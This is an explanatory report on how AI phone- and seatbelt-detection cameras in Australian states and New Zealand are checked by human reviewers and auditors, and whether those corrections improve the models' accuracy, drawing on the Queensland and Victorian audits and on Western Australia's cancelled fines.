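# Human audits of automated enforcement: how corrections are fed back into models, and what this does to accuracy over time

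## How automated enforcement is checked and corrected by people

Automated enforcement uses cameras, sensors and software to identify suspected breaches of the law. Older systems, such as speed cameras, take a measurement that more or less settles the matter. Newer systems use a machine-learning model, a program trained on labelled examples to recognise offences. Its output is closer to an estimate than a measurement. Tax offices, customs services and online platforms use these models to choose which returns, parcels and posts to examine more closely. People then check some of those choices. Officials have described this checking as a way to make the model more accurate over time. Whether it does depends a good deal on which choices people check and what happens to their answers.

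Roadside cameras that look for phones and unworn seatbelts are a convenient example, because several governments have published how theirs work.

### From the road to the courtroom

Each camera trailer in Victoria carries two cameras and an infrared flash, according to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*, a web page for motorists. One picture shows the cabin from the front and another shows it from above, where a phone on the driver's lap would be visible. Queensland's system also records the number plate, the time and place, and the vehicle's speed and direction, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022) from the state's Department of Transport and Main Roads.

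Usually, a model then scores each image for how likely it is to show an offence, and flags the image (passes it on as a suspected offence) if the score is above a set threshold. The Safer Roads Greater Manchester Partnership's *Mobile phone and seat belt traffic survey privacy notice* states that an image goes to human review if the AI "calculates a high probability of an offence". Images that score below the threshold are soon deleted. In Western Australia the software deletes them automatically and permanently, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras* page, and Victorian regulations normally require deletion within 24 hours.

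*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), an audit by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), gives the fullest public account of what happens after an image is flagged. A staff member at Jenoptik, the contractor that runs the cameras, first checks the image. A team leader confirms that the camera session was valid, for instance that the trailer stood in the right place. Two staff members then judge the image independently, and a team leader decides if they disagree. Images that still look like offences, or that leave the reviewers unsure, go to Victoria Police, and only the police can issue the fine. These steps are all case review, in which a person checks an individual flagged case before a penalty.

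For every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software flagged 147, the reviewers sent 7 of those to the police, and the police fined 6. No case reviewer saw the 853 vehicles that the software did not flag.

Other places use shorter review processes. Waka Kotahi NZ Transport Agency's *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection trial* (2023) describes a 2022 trial in Auckland in which reviewers saw cropped images in random order, with nothing to identify the driver or the location, and clicked yes or no. Sussex Police have at least two assessors look at images without personal details before an officer sees them. Human review is not technically necessary, and the motoring site WhichCar reported that the transport agency in New South Wales had proposed dropping it and issuing penalty notices directly from the model's decisions, though the proposal had not yet gone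 to the government. Reviewers in that state had rejected more than 15 per cent of the seatbelt cases that the software flagged.

Once a notice arrives, the registered owner in Queensland can view the images, name someone else as the driver, report that the car was stolen or sold, or provide a medical seatbelt exemption. Drivers in Queensland and Victoria can also go to court. In Victoria the police bear the cost and risk of those proceedings, which VAGO regards as an incentive to get the decision right in the first place.

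### Counting the errors

A system like this can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flagged case in which the driver committed no offence, and a miss is an offence that the model did not flag. The counts below are invented and describe a road that carries 10,000 vehicles.

| | Offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
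| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are offences, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are offences, here 80 of 400, or 20 per cent. Recall is the share of all offences that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.

"Accuracy" can be misleading when offences are this rare. The model in the table is right about 9,660 vehicles in 10,000, fewer than the 9,900 that a model would get right by flagging nobody. An accuracy figure from a vendor or a minister is therefore hard to interpret unless they specify whether it means precision, recall or the share of all vehicles classified correctly.

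Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. Suppose the operator raises it until the model flags only 100 vehicles, of which 60 are real offences. Precision rises from 20 to 60 per cent, recall falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and reviewers have a quarter as many cases to check. Victoria seems to use a low threshold, since only about 4 in 100 flagged cases there end in a fine. That figure probably understates the software's precision slightly, because reviewers also reject pictures too unclear to prove an offence.

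These figures can also change when nobody alters the model. Drift is a change over time in the cases, or in what counts as an offence, that alters a model's accuracy. During the Auckland trial, moisture got into the cameras and fogged the lenses, which sometimes made the images poor. Drift can also occur because enforcement succeeds. If offences on the invented road fall by half, the same model flags 40 offences and about 322 innocent drivers, and its precision falls from 20 to 11 per cent. Victoria's government reports that the share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt rules fell from 0.69 per cent in mid-2023 to 0.47 per cent two years later.

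### Who can find which errors

Case reviews are by far the largest source of corrections, but they cover only the top row of the table. A reviewer who rejects a picture of a driver holding a wallet has found a false alarm. Reviewers can't find any of the 20 misses in the bottom row, because they never see those images. They also make mistakes, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. A second reviewer may catch some of these mistakes, which is why Queensland's 2022 design had quality officers check the adjudicators' decisions.

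An audit sample is a set of decisions that people recheck to measure how well the system works, rather than to decide the cases. The errors it can reveal depend on which cases the auditor draws from. A sample of flagged cases can reveal false alarms and reviewers' mistakes, but not violations the model missed. A random audit draws by chance from all cases, including those the model didn't flag, and is the only routine check that can find those misses.

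The Auckland trial included an external audit of randomly sampled images. The plan was to collect six sets of 200 images, each from one site, but a configuration fault left the auditor with 487 images instead of 1,200. The software found 14 offending drivers in them and the auditor found 17, so the Waka Kotahi NZ Transport Agency concluded that the system detects over 82 per cent of offences. This estimate of recall assumes that the auditor's 17 included all 14 of the software's. It is imprecise because it rests on only three missed drivers, but reviews of flagged cases could not have produced it, since they leave out the drivers the software missed.

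Deletion rules make random audits harder. Someone has to retrieve the unflagged images from the camera before the software erases them, and privacy law limits how long the images can be kept. Victoria allows up to six months for monitoring purposes.

Appeals cover the narrowest group of cases, those in which people received a penalty and chose to fight it. They can expose false alarms that every reviewer missed and bring in facts that no photograph contains, such as a doctor's certificate or a theft report. Missed offences stay hidden here too, because nobody appeals against a fine they never received. Some false alarms also stay hidden, because some innocent people will pay without appealing. Upheld appeals are hard to use as training data, because a fine can be wrong even when the software's detection was correct. If a driver with a medical exemption wins, the belt was still unworn, and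 adding the picture to the training data as "no offence" would give the model a false example of a worn seatbelt.

### What a correction changes

If a reviewer decides that the flat, dark object was a wallet, the smallest possible correction is to change that one decision, so that the image goes no further and the driver is not contacted. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023), a catalogue of ways to combine people with models, lists a user's override of a single output as a separate pattern. The override does not change the model, which will flag the next wallet exactly as before.

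The correction may instead change the reviewers' instructions, as it does systematically in Victoria. Jenoptik and the police meet to discuss trends in the images that reviewers were unsure about, and Jenoptik uses the police decisions to improve its verification procedures. Fewer images of drivers with wallets should then reach a police officer, and the fines become more reliable, but the software keeps making the same mistake at the same rate.

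After a run of corrections, the operator might also move the threshold. This changes what the model flags, but the model learns nothing from it and still ranks wallets and phones as it did before. The operator has only chosen a different mix of false alarms and misses.

A model learns in the strict sense when engineers change its weights, the internal numbers that turn a picture into a score. They do this by retraining the model, which means fitting it again on data that include the new human labels. Andersen and Maalej treat this as a separate pattern, continuous learning, and recommend it where the data keep changing, but they warn that both labels and retraining can be expensive. Queensland's 2022 privacy assessment describes such an arrangement, in which training used the reviewers' yes-or-no answers about cropped images. Those answers exist only for images that the model had already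 flagged, a condition known as selective labels. This sort of retraining creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data used to train its later versions.

Public statements often don't distinguish between these changes. In October 2025 Tony Guerrero, a director at the Queensland Audit Office, told a parliamentary committee that the results of the transport department's weekly audits of the phone and seatbelt cameras are "fed back into the model to help train it", according to the transcript of the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). The audit office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), from a month earlier, is worded more carefully. It describes feedback that passes through the department to the vendor, and activities that "support refinements to the AI system". Such a refinement could be retraining, a new threshold or a repair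 to the image cropping.

The same 2022 assessment reports that in New South Wales, the rate of errors found after a fine was issued, through routes including declarations and successful challenges, fell from an initial 4 per cent to below 1 per cent as staff learned from errors. If the figures are right, the fines became more accurate, but this could be because the model improved or only because the people checking it did.

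### One week of a full loop

In a feedback loop that justified the claims made for it, an auditor might start by drawing 1,000 images at random from everything the cameras photographed, before the deletion deadline. Trained people would label each image without seeing the model's answer, and the auditor would then compare their labels with the model's answers. On the invented road, the sample would contain about ten offences. The model would have flagged about eight of them and raised about thirty false alarms.

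The next step, which is easy to skip, is to diagnose the two misses. They might share a cause, such as phones held low against dark clothing. If the cause is instead a fogged lens or a vague rule about what counts as holding a phone, retraining is the wrong response. If the model is at fault, engineers add the new labels to the training data and retrain it. Most of those labels will come from case review rather than the audit. In a programme of Victoria's size, case review produces nearly 40,000 labels a week, all for flagged images.

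The engineers then test the new version against the old one on held-out images, which were not used to train either version. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, describe a similar cycle for military and disaster imagery, and recommend measuring recall on rare classes as well as overall scores. They also recommend more expert review, from which Klawa could benefit as an employee of a company that sells labelling. They warn that if the same labelling error appears in both the training and test images, the model scores better by repeating it. For example, if reviewers habitually labelled wallets as phones in both sets, the model would learn to make the same mistake and still score well.

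Unlike an audit, Cook and Klawa's cycle favours images that are uncertain or confusing for the model, because training on these improves it most. A batch chosen that way can't be used to estimate how often the model errs on ordinary traffic, so a programme needs separate samples for training and for estimating errors.

If the new version performs better than the old one, the operator releases it to the cameras and monitors it for problems, and the auditor draws another sample the following Monday. Real programmes probably complete the later steps far less often than the early ones. Victoria pays an outside company to test software changes before approving them, which sensibly separates testing from the contractor that runs the software. VAGO records two such approvals, in March 2024 and December 2025.

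Detection seems to have improved. In a 2019 trial in Queensland, the software caught 35.1 per cent of phone offences, compared with the 82 per cent in Auckland three years later, and the vendor attributed the difference to better technology. But the roads differed, the Auckland figure comes from 17 offenders, and the vendor did not say how much of the gain, if any, came from people's corrections rather than from better cameras or larger training sets. Evidence on the effect of corrections is needed to support the claim that audit loops make models more accurate. The claim also needs to specify the kind of accuracy, because reviewers regularly produce evidence about precision but hardly any about recall, and fines can become more accurate without the model improving.

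## What government auditors found in Queensland and Victoria

Two Australian audit offices have examined how camera programmes check their software and pass on corrections. The Queensland Audit Office reported on its state's cameras in September 2025, and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) reported on Victoria's in June 2026. The Queensland audit examined whether public bodies manage the ethical risks of AI, and covered both the cameras and QChat, a chatbot for public servants. VAGO asked whether the cameras make Victorian roads safer, and concluded that this is not yet clear. Neither audit set out to measure the software's accuracy.

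VAGO's audit took 11 months and cost A$780,000. Its team read programme documents, interviewed staff and watched Jenoptik's reviewers verify images. VAGO does not mention rechecking a sample of images, so its conclusion that the verification process "is working as intended" concerns procedure rather than error rates. In Queensland, Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told a parliamentary committee that her office had not looked at the code inside the AI systems. The two audits are therefore good evidence of who checks what, but much weaker evidence of error rates.

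### Queensland's weekly checks

An outside vendor owns Queensland's cameras and manages their software. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* identifies the vendor as Acusensus, a listed Australian company. The Department of Transport and Main Roads first deployed the system in July 2021 and signed a contract extension worth A$27.4 million in December 2024. The department can report an error, but it presumably cannot retrain the model itself because Acusensus manages the software.

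Each week, departmental staff check that the software's results agree with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. Every quarter the department meets the vendor to review its performance indicators, several of which concern how accurately the software picks photos for human review. The Queensland Revenue Office, which decides whether to issue the fines, sends representatives to these reviews. The department also passes the Office's feedback on the software to the vendor.

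The department is responsible for the weekly check, not the company selling the software, which is a strength of this arrangement. But the Queensland Audit Office published no results from the check, and its report does not give the size of the weekly sample or the accuracy standard. It also does not explain where the images come from, which matters most for judging the feedback loop. If staff draw them from everything the cameras photograph, the check is a random audit and can find offences the software missed. If staff instead compare the software's answers with decisions case reviewers have already made, the check covers only flagged images, because case reviewers see no others.

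A check of whether auditors agree with the software can pass a fine that should not have been issued. At the committee's briefing, the chair, James Lister, described constituents who had medical reasons for not wearing a seatbelt. One kept a doctor's letter in the glove box, which police officers had accepted for 38 years, but still received a notice from the camera programme. An auditor doing the weekly check would look at the photograph and agree with the software that the belt was unworn, so the decision would count as accurate.

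### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The Queensland Audit Office published counts for each stage of the process in 2024. The table shows these counts alongside VAGO's figures for July 2023 to September 2025, with the share of cases that moved from each stage to the next.

| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Share passed on | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
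| Software checks | 208.4 million assessments | 1.3% | 1,000 | 14.7% |
| Contractor's staff review | 2.7 million | 5.1% | 147 | about 5% |
| Revenue office or police review | 137,000 | 83% | 7 | about 86% |
| Fines | 114,000 | | 6 | |

The Queensland Audit Office presents its counts as an insight into the programme's accuracy, and notes that the software cut the assessments needing human review by 98.7 per cent. That figure measures saved labour. Discarding 98.7 per cent of images at random would save just as much labour and lose nearly all the offences. Judging accuracy requires knowing how many offences were among the 205.7 million assessments that the software discarded. If only one in 2,000 contained an offence, the programme missed about 103,000 offences that year, almost as many as it caught. That rate is hypothetical, but the published counts are compatible with both it and a rate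 of almost zero.

At the next stage, the vendor's reviewers rejected about 19 of every 20 flagged cases. The Queensland Audit Office regards the large number of reviews as a safeguard, because it lets people check more of the software's decisions "while its accuracy is improved". This suggests the programme deliberately uses a low threshold. That is reasonable for a young system, since more borderline offences reach a person and reviewers produce about 52,000 labels a week, though only for flagged images.

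The revenue office, where two people review every potential offence, then turned down about 23,000 cases, or 17 per cent. These may be the most useful corrections in the process, because the software and a vendor's reviewer had both judged each case to be an offence, so the rejections include the pictures most likely to mislead both. But the audit report does not break them down by cause, which matters because a picture of a wallet belongs in the training data as a false alarm, while one rejected for an unreadable number plate does not. The report also does not make clear whether the vendor receives each rejected case or only hears about general patterns.

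The count of 114,000 fines includes some that officials later withdrew, so the number that stood is lower. The published total does not separately show the cases in which all the reviewers had agreed on a fine that was later cancelled.

### Why the two states' figures are hard to compare

In the table, Victoria's rates of software flags and fines are both about eleven times Queensland's, but they can't be compared directly because VAGO counted vehicles and the Queensland Audit Office counted assessments. The software can assess the same photo of the same vehicle twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The figures therefore don't reliably show whether Victoria's software flags drivers more often than Queensland's, or whether Victorian drivers are more likely to be fined.

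If every Queensland vehicle received two assessments, the programme fined about 1.1 drivers per 1,000 vehicles, still far below Victoria's 6. Repeat assessments would explain the whole gap only if each vehicle received about eleven. That might be possible if the software examines several photos for several offences and for both front-seat occupants, but the audit report doesn't give the average number of assessments per vehicle.

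Other differences probably contribute. Queensland had been using its cameras for two years longer when Victoria began issuing fines, so more of its drivers may have changed their habits. It also ran 12 fixed lanes alongside nine portable devices, and commuters can learn where a fixed camera is, while Victoria's cameras move between sites on a monthly roster. The periods also differ, and the thresholds may too.

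The later stages are easier to compare, because the number of assessments per vehicle matters less once the software has flagged a suspected offence. In both states, about 4 per cent of flagged cases ended in a fine. The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because VAGO rounded its figures. Its full totals are 188,493 fines from 31,437,979 vehicles, so the police upheld somewhere between 80 and 92 per cent of the cases they received. If reviewers are stricter in one state than the other, that could also hide a difference between the two models.

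### Who checks the contractor in Victoria

In Victoria, Jenoptik operates the cameras, manages the software and, partly through a subcontractor, supplies the people who review what the software flags. VAGO found that their several rounds of review identify offences effectively and reduce the risk of wrong fines.

The process is designed to protect drivers, which makes its decisions awkward to use as training data. Jenoptik's staff can reject an image if they are not sure that it shows an offence. This is the right result for the driver, but an unclear image may still show a phone. If engineers labelled every rejected image "no phone", they would teach the model to ignore blurred phones. Any system that reuses these decisions for training has to record why the reviewer rejected each image.

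The Department of Justice and Community Safety, which is responsible for the programme, judges Jenoptik against 21 performance indicators. Eight concern the accuracy of the cameras, the software and the reviewers, and the others cover speed and compliance with the contract. Jenoptik reports on all of them monthly. The department checks some of the results by sampling Jenoptik's data but accepts others without verifying them.

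VAGO does not list which indicators fall into each group, so it is unclear whether the unverified ones include the most important measures of accuracy. The one accuracy target it quotes is that the cameras must capture clear and usable images of at least 95 per cent of cars. This target measures image quality, so the system could meet it even if the software misread half of those images. VAGO found no false reporting by Jenoptik, but the company has an interest in favourable figures because it must meet targets, and it controls the software, the first reviews and part of the evidence about both.

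### The missing software version

VAGO describes better software mainly as a way to save effort. If the model rules out more innocent drivers by itself, Jenoptik's staff have fewer images to review. This is a fair aim, but an upgrade could also achieve it by flagging fewer drivers overall, including offenders. A proper test therefore has to count the offenders missed by the old and new versions as well as the images each one flags.

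In March 2024 the department approved new software after tests by its outside company, and Jenoptik tried it on two cameras. The department has no record of what happened after May 2024, so it could not be certain which version its cameras were using until December 2025, when it approved another update and Jenoptik installed it on every camera. The department monitored that update, but VAGO judged in June 2026 that it was too soon to know whether the software had improved.

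The gap lasted 21 months, which weakens any claim about learning over time. Two cameras ran the new software and the others ran the old. Bicycle Network, a cycling organisation, said the fleet had nine trailers. The department could have moved the two test cameras through the same sites as the others and had people label a random sample from each group. That could have shown whether the new version caught more offenders or only flagged fewer drivers.

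The missing record also affects VAGO's own counts, because 19 of the 27 months they cover fall inside the gap. The figure of 147 flagged vehicles in 1,000 is therefore an average over an uncertain mix of software versions. If the share of flagged drivers who were fined had doubled partway through, nobody could have tied the change to a particular version. The gap also makes corrections somewhat less useful, because engineers who don't know which version of a model made a mistake can't tell whether they have already fixed the problem.

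### Privacy rules and the need for examples

Most people the cameras photograph have done nothing wrong, and Victorian law limits how long the state can keep pictures of the inside of their cars. The Road Safety (General) Regulations 2019 allow 24 hours for images that the software rejects, 30 days for images that a person later rejects, and six months for monitoring.

These limits are reasonable protections, but they remove the examples most needed to train the software. The 24-hour limit depends on the software's decision, so when the software misses a driver holding a phone, the only evidence of the mistake is due for deletion within a day. Pictures of wallets and other false alarms are kept somewhat longer, and the limits do not apply to pictures of confirmed offences. An archive that followed these rules would eventually consist mostly of offences the software had already flagged, with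 few innocent drivers and no missed offenders.

The department has a procedure for checking the software by retrieving images from the cameras and reviewing them for accuracy. This could be the random audit that case review can't replace, if staff choose the images at random and include rejected ones. VAGO does not say how staff choose the images, and it reports no results. Nothing in its account suggests that the regulations forbid such a check, as long as staff collect the images quickly and delete them within six months.

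VAGO found that the department kept some of the images it was using to check the software for longer than six months. The department had also emailed rejected images to Jenoptik to ask how the company had reached its decisions, and kept some of those emails too long. The written procedure allowed the department to keep images indefinitely if it used them to improve the software, and VAGO concluded that this exception led to breaches of the regulations. Jenoptik's backup system had also been archiving images for seven years, which the company corrected in February 2026 because of the audit.

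The department said it deleted the images late because it needed them to answer an information request from VAGO, which was then auditing the validation of fines revenue. VAGO replied that the department had never warned it of the problem, and that it had seen no evidence that the department considered the regulation when responding to the request. Whoever is right, a check on one part of a programme can conflict with the rules for another.

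Keeping images indefinitely would let engineers test each new version of the model on the same labelled images and recheck an old image if they came to doubt its label. Under a six-month limit, images of innocent drivers in a test set from March 2024 would have been deleted long before December 2025. The department could partly work around this by running the old and new versions side by side on fresh images, as long as it knows which version is the old one, and by keeping the tallies of right and wrong answers after deleting the images. A retrained model also keeps what it learned from an image after the image is deleted, but it is less clear that the rules allow training at all, since the six-month allowance is for monitoring.

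VAGO recommended that the department change its procedures to comply with the regulations. It did not recommend a new exception for training or testing. Putting privacy first in this way is defensible, but the department will have to check its software with small, short-lived samples unless the government changes the law.

### Whether anyone publishes accuracy over time

Neither Queensland nor Victoria appears to publish regular figures on the precision or recall of its cameras. Queensland's audit gives counts for one year. If the department published the same four numbers every quarter, along with the threshold and software version, outsiders could see whether the share of flagged cases that survive review was rising, but not how many offences the cameras missed.

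Victoria publishes more, but little of it concerns the model. The "Camera accuracy" section of the Victorian Government's page for motorists lists checks that operators make before and after each session, such as whether the camera is correctly aligned. These checks may prevent bad photographs, but they do not test how the software interprets images. Speed cameras are examined more formally. According to the Victorian Government's *Road safety camera testing, certification and maintenance*, independent officers test, certify and seal mobile speed cameras once a year. An officer can check a speed camera's reading against a known speed, but testing an image model requires a large set of pictures whose correct labels people have already agreed on.

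In April 2023 the Road Safety Camera Commissioner promised, in *New road safety cameras launched in Victoria* (2023), careful monitoring of whether the new technology operated with "a high standard of accuracy". The Victorian Government's *Road safety camera system oversight* also describes independent reviews of the accuracy and reliability of the state's road safety cameras. VAGO's audit cites no error rate from either source.

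The state releases quarterly counts of offences, but these don't measure how much the software has improved. Concrete Playground, a lifestyle site, reported 15,700 offences for July to September 2025. The government's figure for January to March 2026, after the December software update, is 19,583, an increase of 25 per cent. The update may have contributed, but Bicycle Network reported 19,063 fines for January to March 2025, before the update, so the time of year could account for most of the rise. The number also depends on how many hours the cameras operate, where they stand and how people drive.

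Victoria's published rate of non-compliance has fallen since mid-2023, which VAGO cites as possible evidence of better behaviour. The rate seems to be offences divided by vehicles photographed, in which case it would also fall if the software began to miss more offenders. That calculation fits the figures for July to September 2025, when 15,700 offences at the published rate of 0.47 per cent would imply about 3.3 million vehicles, close to the programme's quarterly average of 3.5 million.

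Surveys by the state's Transport Accident Commission give some reason for caution. The share of people who reported using a phone while driving was 52 per cent in both 2022 and 2024, and the share of drivers who admitted to wearing a seatbelt improperly rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per cent. Survey answers can be unreliable, and they cover habits rather than single trips, so they don't prove that the cameras are missing more people. VAGO calls the evidence on behaviour mixed. A regular random audit would help settle the question by estimating how common these offences are without relying on what the software flagged.

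Queensland's 2022 privacy assessment reports that errors found after a fine fell in New South Wales. This is the nearest thing to a trend for New South Wales, but it reflects the whole review process and not just the software. The state's 2019 pilot detected more than 100,000 drivers, according to Bicycle Network's *Phone and seatbelt detection cameras turned on in Victoria*, but that count doesn't show how many offenders the cameras missed.

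### Whether corrections become training labels

For Queensland, the evidence that corrections reach the training data is the 2022 privacy assessment and Tony Guerrero's remark to the parliamentary committee. Guerrero's remark is the only direct statement about the weekly audits, and his office had not examined the code of the vendor's system he was describing. Acusensus has probably trained its model on some human decisions, but it is much less certain that a given week's audit results are used to train the next version.

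There is less evidence from Victoria. VAGO says Jenoptik's software uses "built-in rules" to decide whether an offence appears to have occurred, which could describe software with or without a model that engineers retrain. The strongest hint of retraining is the department's procedure, which makes an exception for images used to improve the software. Those images could have been training examples or could have helped the outside company test a change that Jenoptik had made for other reasons.

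Neither audit shows that a person's correction led to a new version of the software and then to a lower error rate. Victoria has an outside company test new versions, which is a better arrangement than Queensland's, but Queensland checks the version in use more regularly. A programme with both outside testing and regular checks could measure whether its corrections worked if it also recorded which software each camera was running.

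### The replies, and what has happened since

Queensland's transport department accepted the recommendations that the Queensland Audit Office addressed to it. Its director-general, Sally Stannard, pointed out in a letter published with the audit report that the cameras predated the state's AI governance policy. The department promised to complete an ethical risk assessment of the cameras by 31 December 2025, and gave early 2027 as the date for its wider governance reforms. The assessment should examine reliability as one of several ethical principles. In its seven recommendations, however, the audit office did not ask the department to publish its weekly results or estimate how many offences the software misses.

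By April 2026, the Queensland Parliament's *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2*, the committee's web page on the audit, listed the October 2025 briefing but no committee report. In August 2026, Acusensus' *Continuing Our Collaborative Work in Queensland to Change Behaviours and Save Lives* (2026) announced further work with the department and cited about 15 fewer deaths a year among people not wearing seatbelts over the previous two years. If the cameras contributed to that fall, the benefit would be much greater than that of an improvement in precision. It would not show that the model is learning, however, because drivers can respond to the threat of a fine either way.

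The department, Jenoptik and Victoria Police all sent VAGO formal replies. The department accepted the recommendations to verify Jenoptik's self-reported data and to stop keeping images for too long. It only partly accepted a recommendation to improve how it measures the programme's contribution to road safety. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the department had asked VAGO to change how it presented research estimates as targets, and that the police agreed they could improve how they choose camera sites.

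Victoria also introduced rules in February 2026 that expanded the legal framework for the cameras, Concrete Playground reported. An independent evaluation of the programme, due to finish in May 2027, will examine whether the cameras have reduced crashes, injuries and deaths, and whether the state deploys them fairly between Melbourne and the regions. VAGO's outline of the evaluation does not include the accuracy of the software or the effect of the December 2025 update.

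## Wrong fines that passed human review

Cancelled fines are a poor guide to the mistakes that human reviewers miss, because officials cancel fines for many reasons and most drivers never ask them to. Both supporters and critics of the cameras still use cancelled fines this way, because a fine cancelled after a driver complained had already passed every human check.

### Western Australia's cancelled fines

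Western Australia's new cameras began issuing fines on 8 October 2025. By 17 April 2026 the state had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines worth more than A$29 million, according to WhichCar. Drivers requested reviews of 3,381 fines, and the state cancelled 2,043. The WA Government says at least two people independently judge each flagged image before a fine goes out, and an official looks at it again if the driver asks for a review.

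| Share | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 3,381 of 53,890 | Seatbelt fines that drivers challenged |
| 60% | 2,043 of 3,381 | Challenged fines that the state cancelled |
| 3.8% | 2,043 of 53,890 | All seatbelt fines that the state cancelled |

The 60 per cent and 3.8 per cent figures describe the same 2,043 cancellations, and neither is the model's error rate. Critics of the cameras tend to quote the 60 per cent figure, while the government tends to quote the 3.8 per cent figure.

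Many of the cancelled fines probably rested on a correct reading of the image. Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, said the state had waived fines for people caught several times in quick succession (Ho, 2026, *'Outrageous Mess'*, ABC News). Suppose a passenger travels to work every day with the belt under one arm, and the cameras photograph the car three times before the first letter arrives. The software has read all three images correctly. If the department keeps the first fine and waives the other two, it adds two cancellations to the total, but neither was a false alarm.

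Officials have described the size of this group differently. According to WAtoday's *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* (2026), Premier Roger Cook attributed the withdrawals to repeat fines in general, while the minister spoke only of "a number of fines". The department told WAtoday that its data showed 99 per cent of infringements were issued correctly. If that applies to seatbelt fines, about 540 were wrong, or roughly a quarter of the number cancelled. The department must then regard most of its cancellations as leniency towards drivers who had committed an offence.

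WAtoday's totals for all the cameras' fines give this some support. The state issued 184,232 speeding, phone and seatbelt fines in about six months and withdrew 5,237 on appeal. If the 5,237 include the seatbelt cancellations, officials also withdrew about 2.5 per cent of the speeding and phone fines. A misread image can't explain the withdrawn speeding fines, because speeding fines depend on a measurement. However, the 2.5 per cent combines speeding and phone fines, and phone fines could account for a large part of it.

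### What appeals leave out

The other problem is that nobody challenged 50,509 of the seatbelt fines. Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that Whitby argued that because the state had withdrawn so few fines, "the vast majority of fines are accurate". This conclusion follows only if most people who were wrongly fined appealed.

Two hypothetical scenarios fit the published counts equally well. In the first, the software and the reviewers misread 400 of the images behind the fines. Drivers successfully challenged 300 of those fines, and the state cancelled another 1,743 fines out of leniency. In the second, the software and the reviewers misread 6,000 images, but only 1,500 of the affected drivers appealed, all successfully, and the state cancelled another 543 fines out of leniency. Both scenarios produce 2,043 cancellations, but the share of fines based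 on a misread image is 0.7 per cent in the first and 11 per cent in the second.

The first version is probably closer to the truth. The average seatbelt fine was about A$540, which gives drivers good reason to complain if the photograph shows a properly worn belt. But a driver fined over a passenger's belt may not remember the trip and may assume the camera was right. The state could test which version is correct by having people recheck a random sample of the fines that drivers paid without complaint.

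Even that sample would measure only the errors that remain after human review. The 53,890 fines exclude every flagged image that the adjudicators rejected and every offence the software missed. A model could therefore raise many false alarms and still produce few cancelled fines if the reviewers were careful.

In February 2025, Queensland MP Michael Berkman asked the state's transport minister for the software's false positive and false negative rates in accuracy tests, and for the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. He also asked whether the figures agreed (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). These are the right figures to ask for, but there is no reason to expect them to match. The first two measure the software before anyone has reviewed its output. The third also depends on the reviewers, the appeal rules and how willing people are to complain.

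### The minister's case and the critics'

Whitby mainly argued that the cameras save lives by changing behaviour. The state detected 114,000 seatbelt offences during an eight-month trial without fines, and he took the lower number since then as a sign that drivers had responded. The periods differ in length, but the monthly rate fell by about 40 per cent. Some of that fall could have other causes, such as officials counting offences more strictly once fines began or the cameras being in different places.

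He also saw the successful appeals as a strength, since people with a legitimate complaint got "a fair crack". This is a reasonable defence of the appeals process but a weaker defence of the fines, because drivers have to appeal to benefit from it.

Ross Taylor of Perth, who coordinates the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, has argued that most of the people caught were buckled in. The trial suggested that the state would fine roughly 100,000 people each year. Taylor told ABC Radio that, by his own estimate, "something like 90,000" of them would be in cars where a passenger had briefly moved the sash. He wanted the government to send warnings in these cases, and said it had not done so because it would lose most of the revenue.

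Taylor and the department may largely agree on what the pictures show. Wearing a belt incorrectly is an offence in Western Australia, and the government's advice to motorists specifically covers belts tucked under an arm. Software that flags such a belt has applied the rule as written. Taylor objects to the rule, and to the use of a photograph that cannot show whether the belt was out of place for a second or for the whole journey. Retraining the model on more accurate labels would not address either complaint. The government could adopt his proposal by having reviewers separate unbuckled belts from misplaced ones and sending warnings for the misplaced ones.

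Other critics do blame the software. Avinash Singh of Astor Legal told WhichCar that cameras often mistake wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. He is describing cases that reached a lawyer, so they illustrate what reviewers can let through but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. They also concern phones, while the disputed Western Australian figures concern seatbelts. A later WhichCar article nevertheless described all of the roughly 2,000 withdrawn seatbelt fines as "incorrectly issued", which is a stronger claim than the state's explanation supports.

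Basil Zempilas, the state opposition leader, said the government should have fixed these problems during the trial. Checks at that stage could have found misread images. The trial was less likely to reveal the facts that drivers later raised in their appeals, because they had little reason to dispute penalties they didn't have to pay.

### When the image is right and the case fails

The courts then gave the state another reason to cancel fines. Hugo Burton was fined after his passenger moved the seatbelt under his arm during a trip. ABC News reported that Burton represented himself in court in January 2026 and won. The magistrate, Kerry Magee, agreed that it was not reasonable to expect him to keep looking across at his passenger, so Burton did not need to show that the camera had misread the belt.

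By September, police were dropping hundreds of similar cases because they struggled to prove that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted, according to WhichCar. Police commissioner Col Blanch said these cases had "no reasonable prospect" of conviction when drivers offered a reasonable defence. By then, the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and overturned about 5,700, or 7 per cent.

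The share of fines overturned had nearly doubled in five months. Between the two counts, the state issued about 27,000 fines and overturned about 3,700, although many of those overturned would have been issued before April. The September count may also include court cases that the April count left out. The change in how police and prosecutors handled passenger cases could explain the rise without any change in the model, so treating the overturned share as an error rate could wrongly suggest that the software had become much worse.

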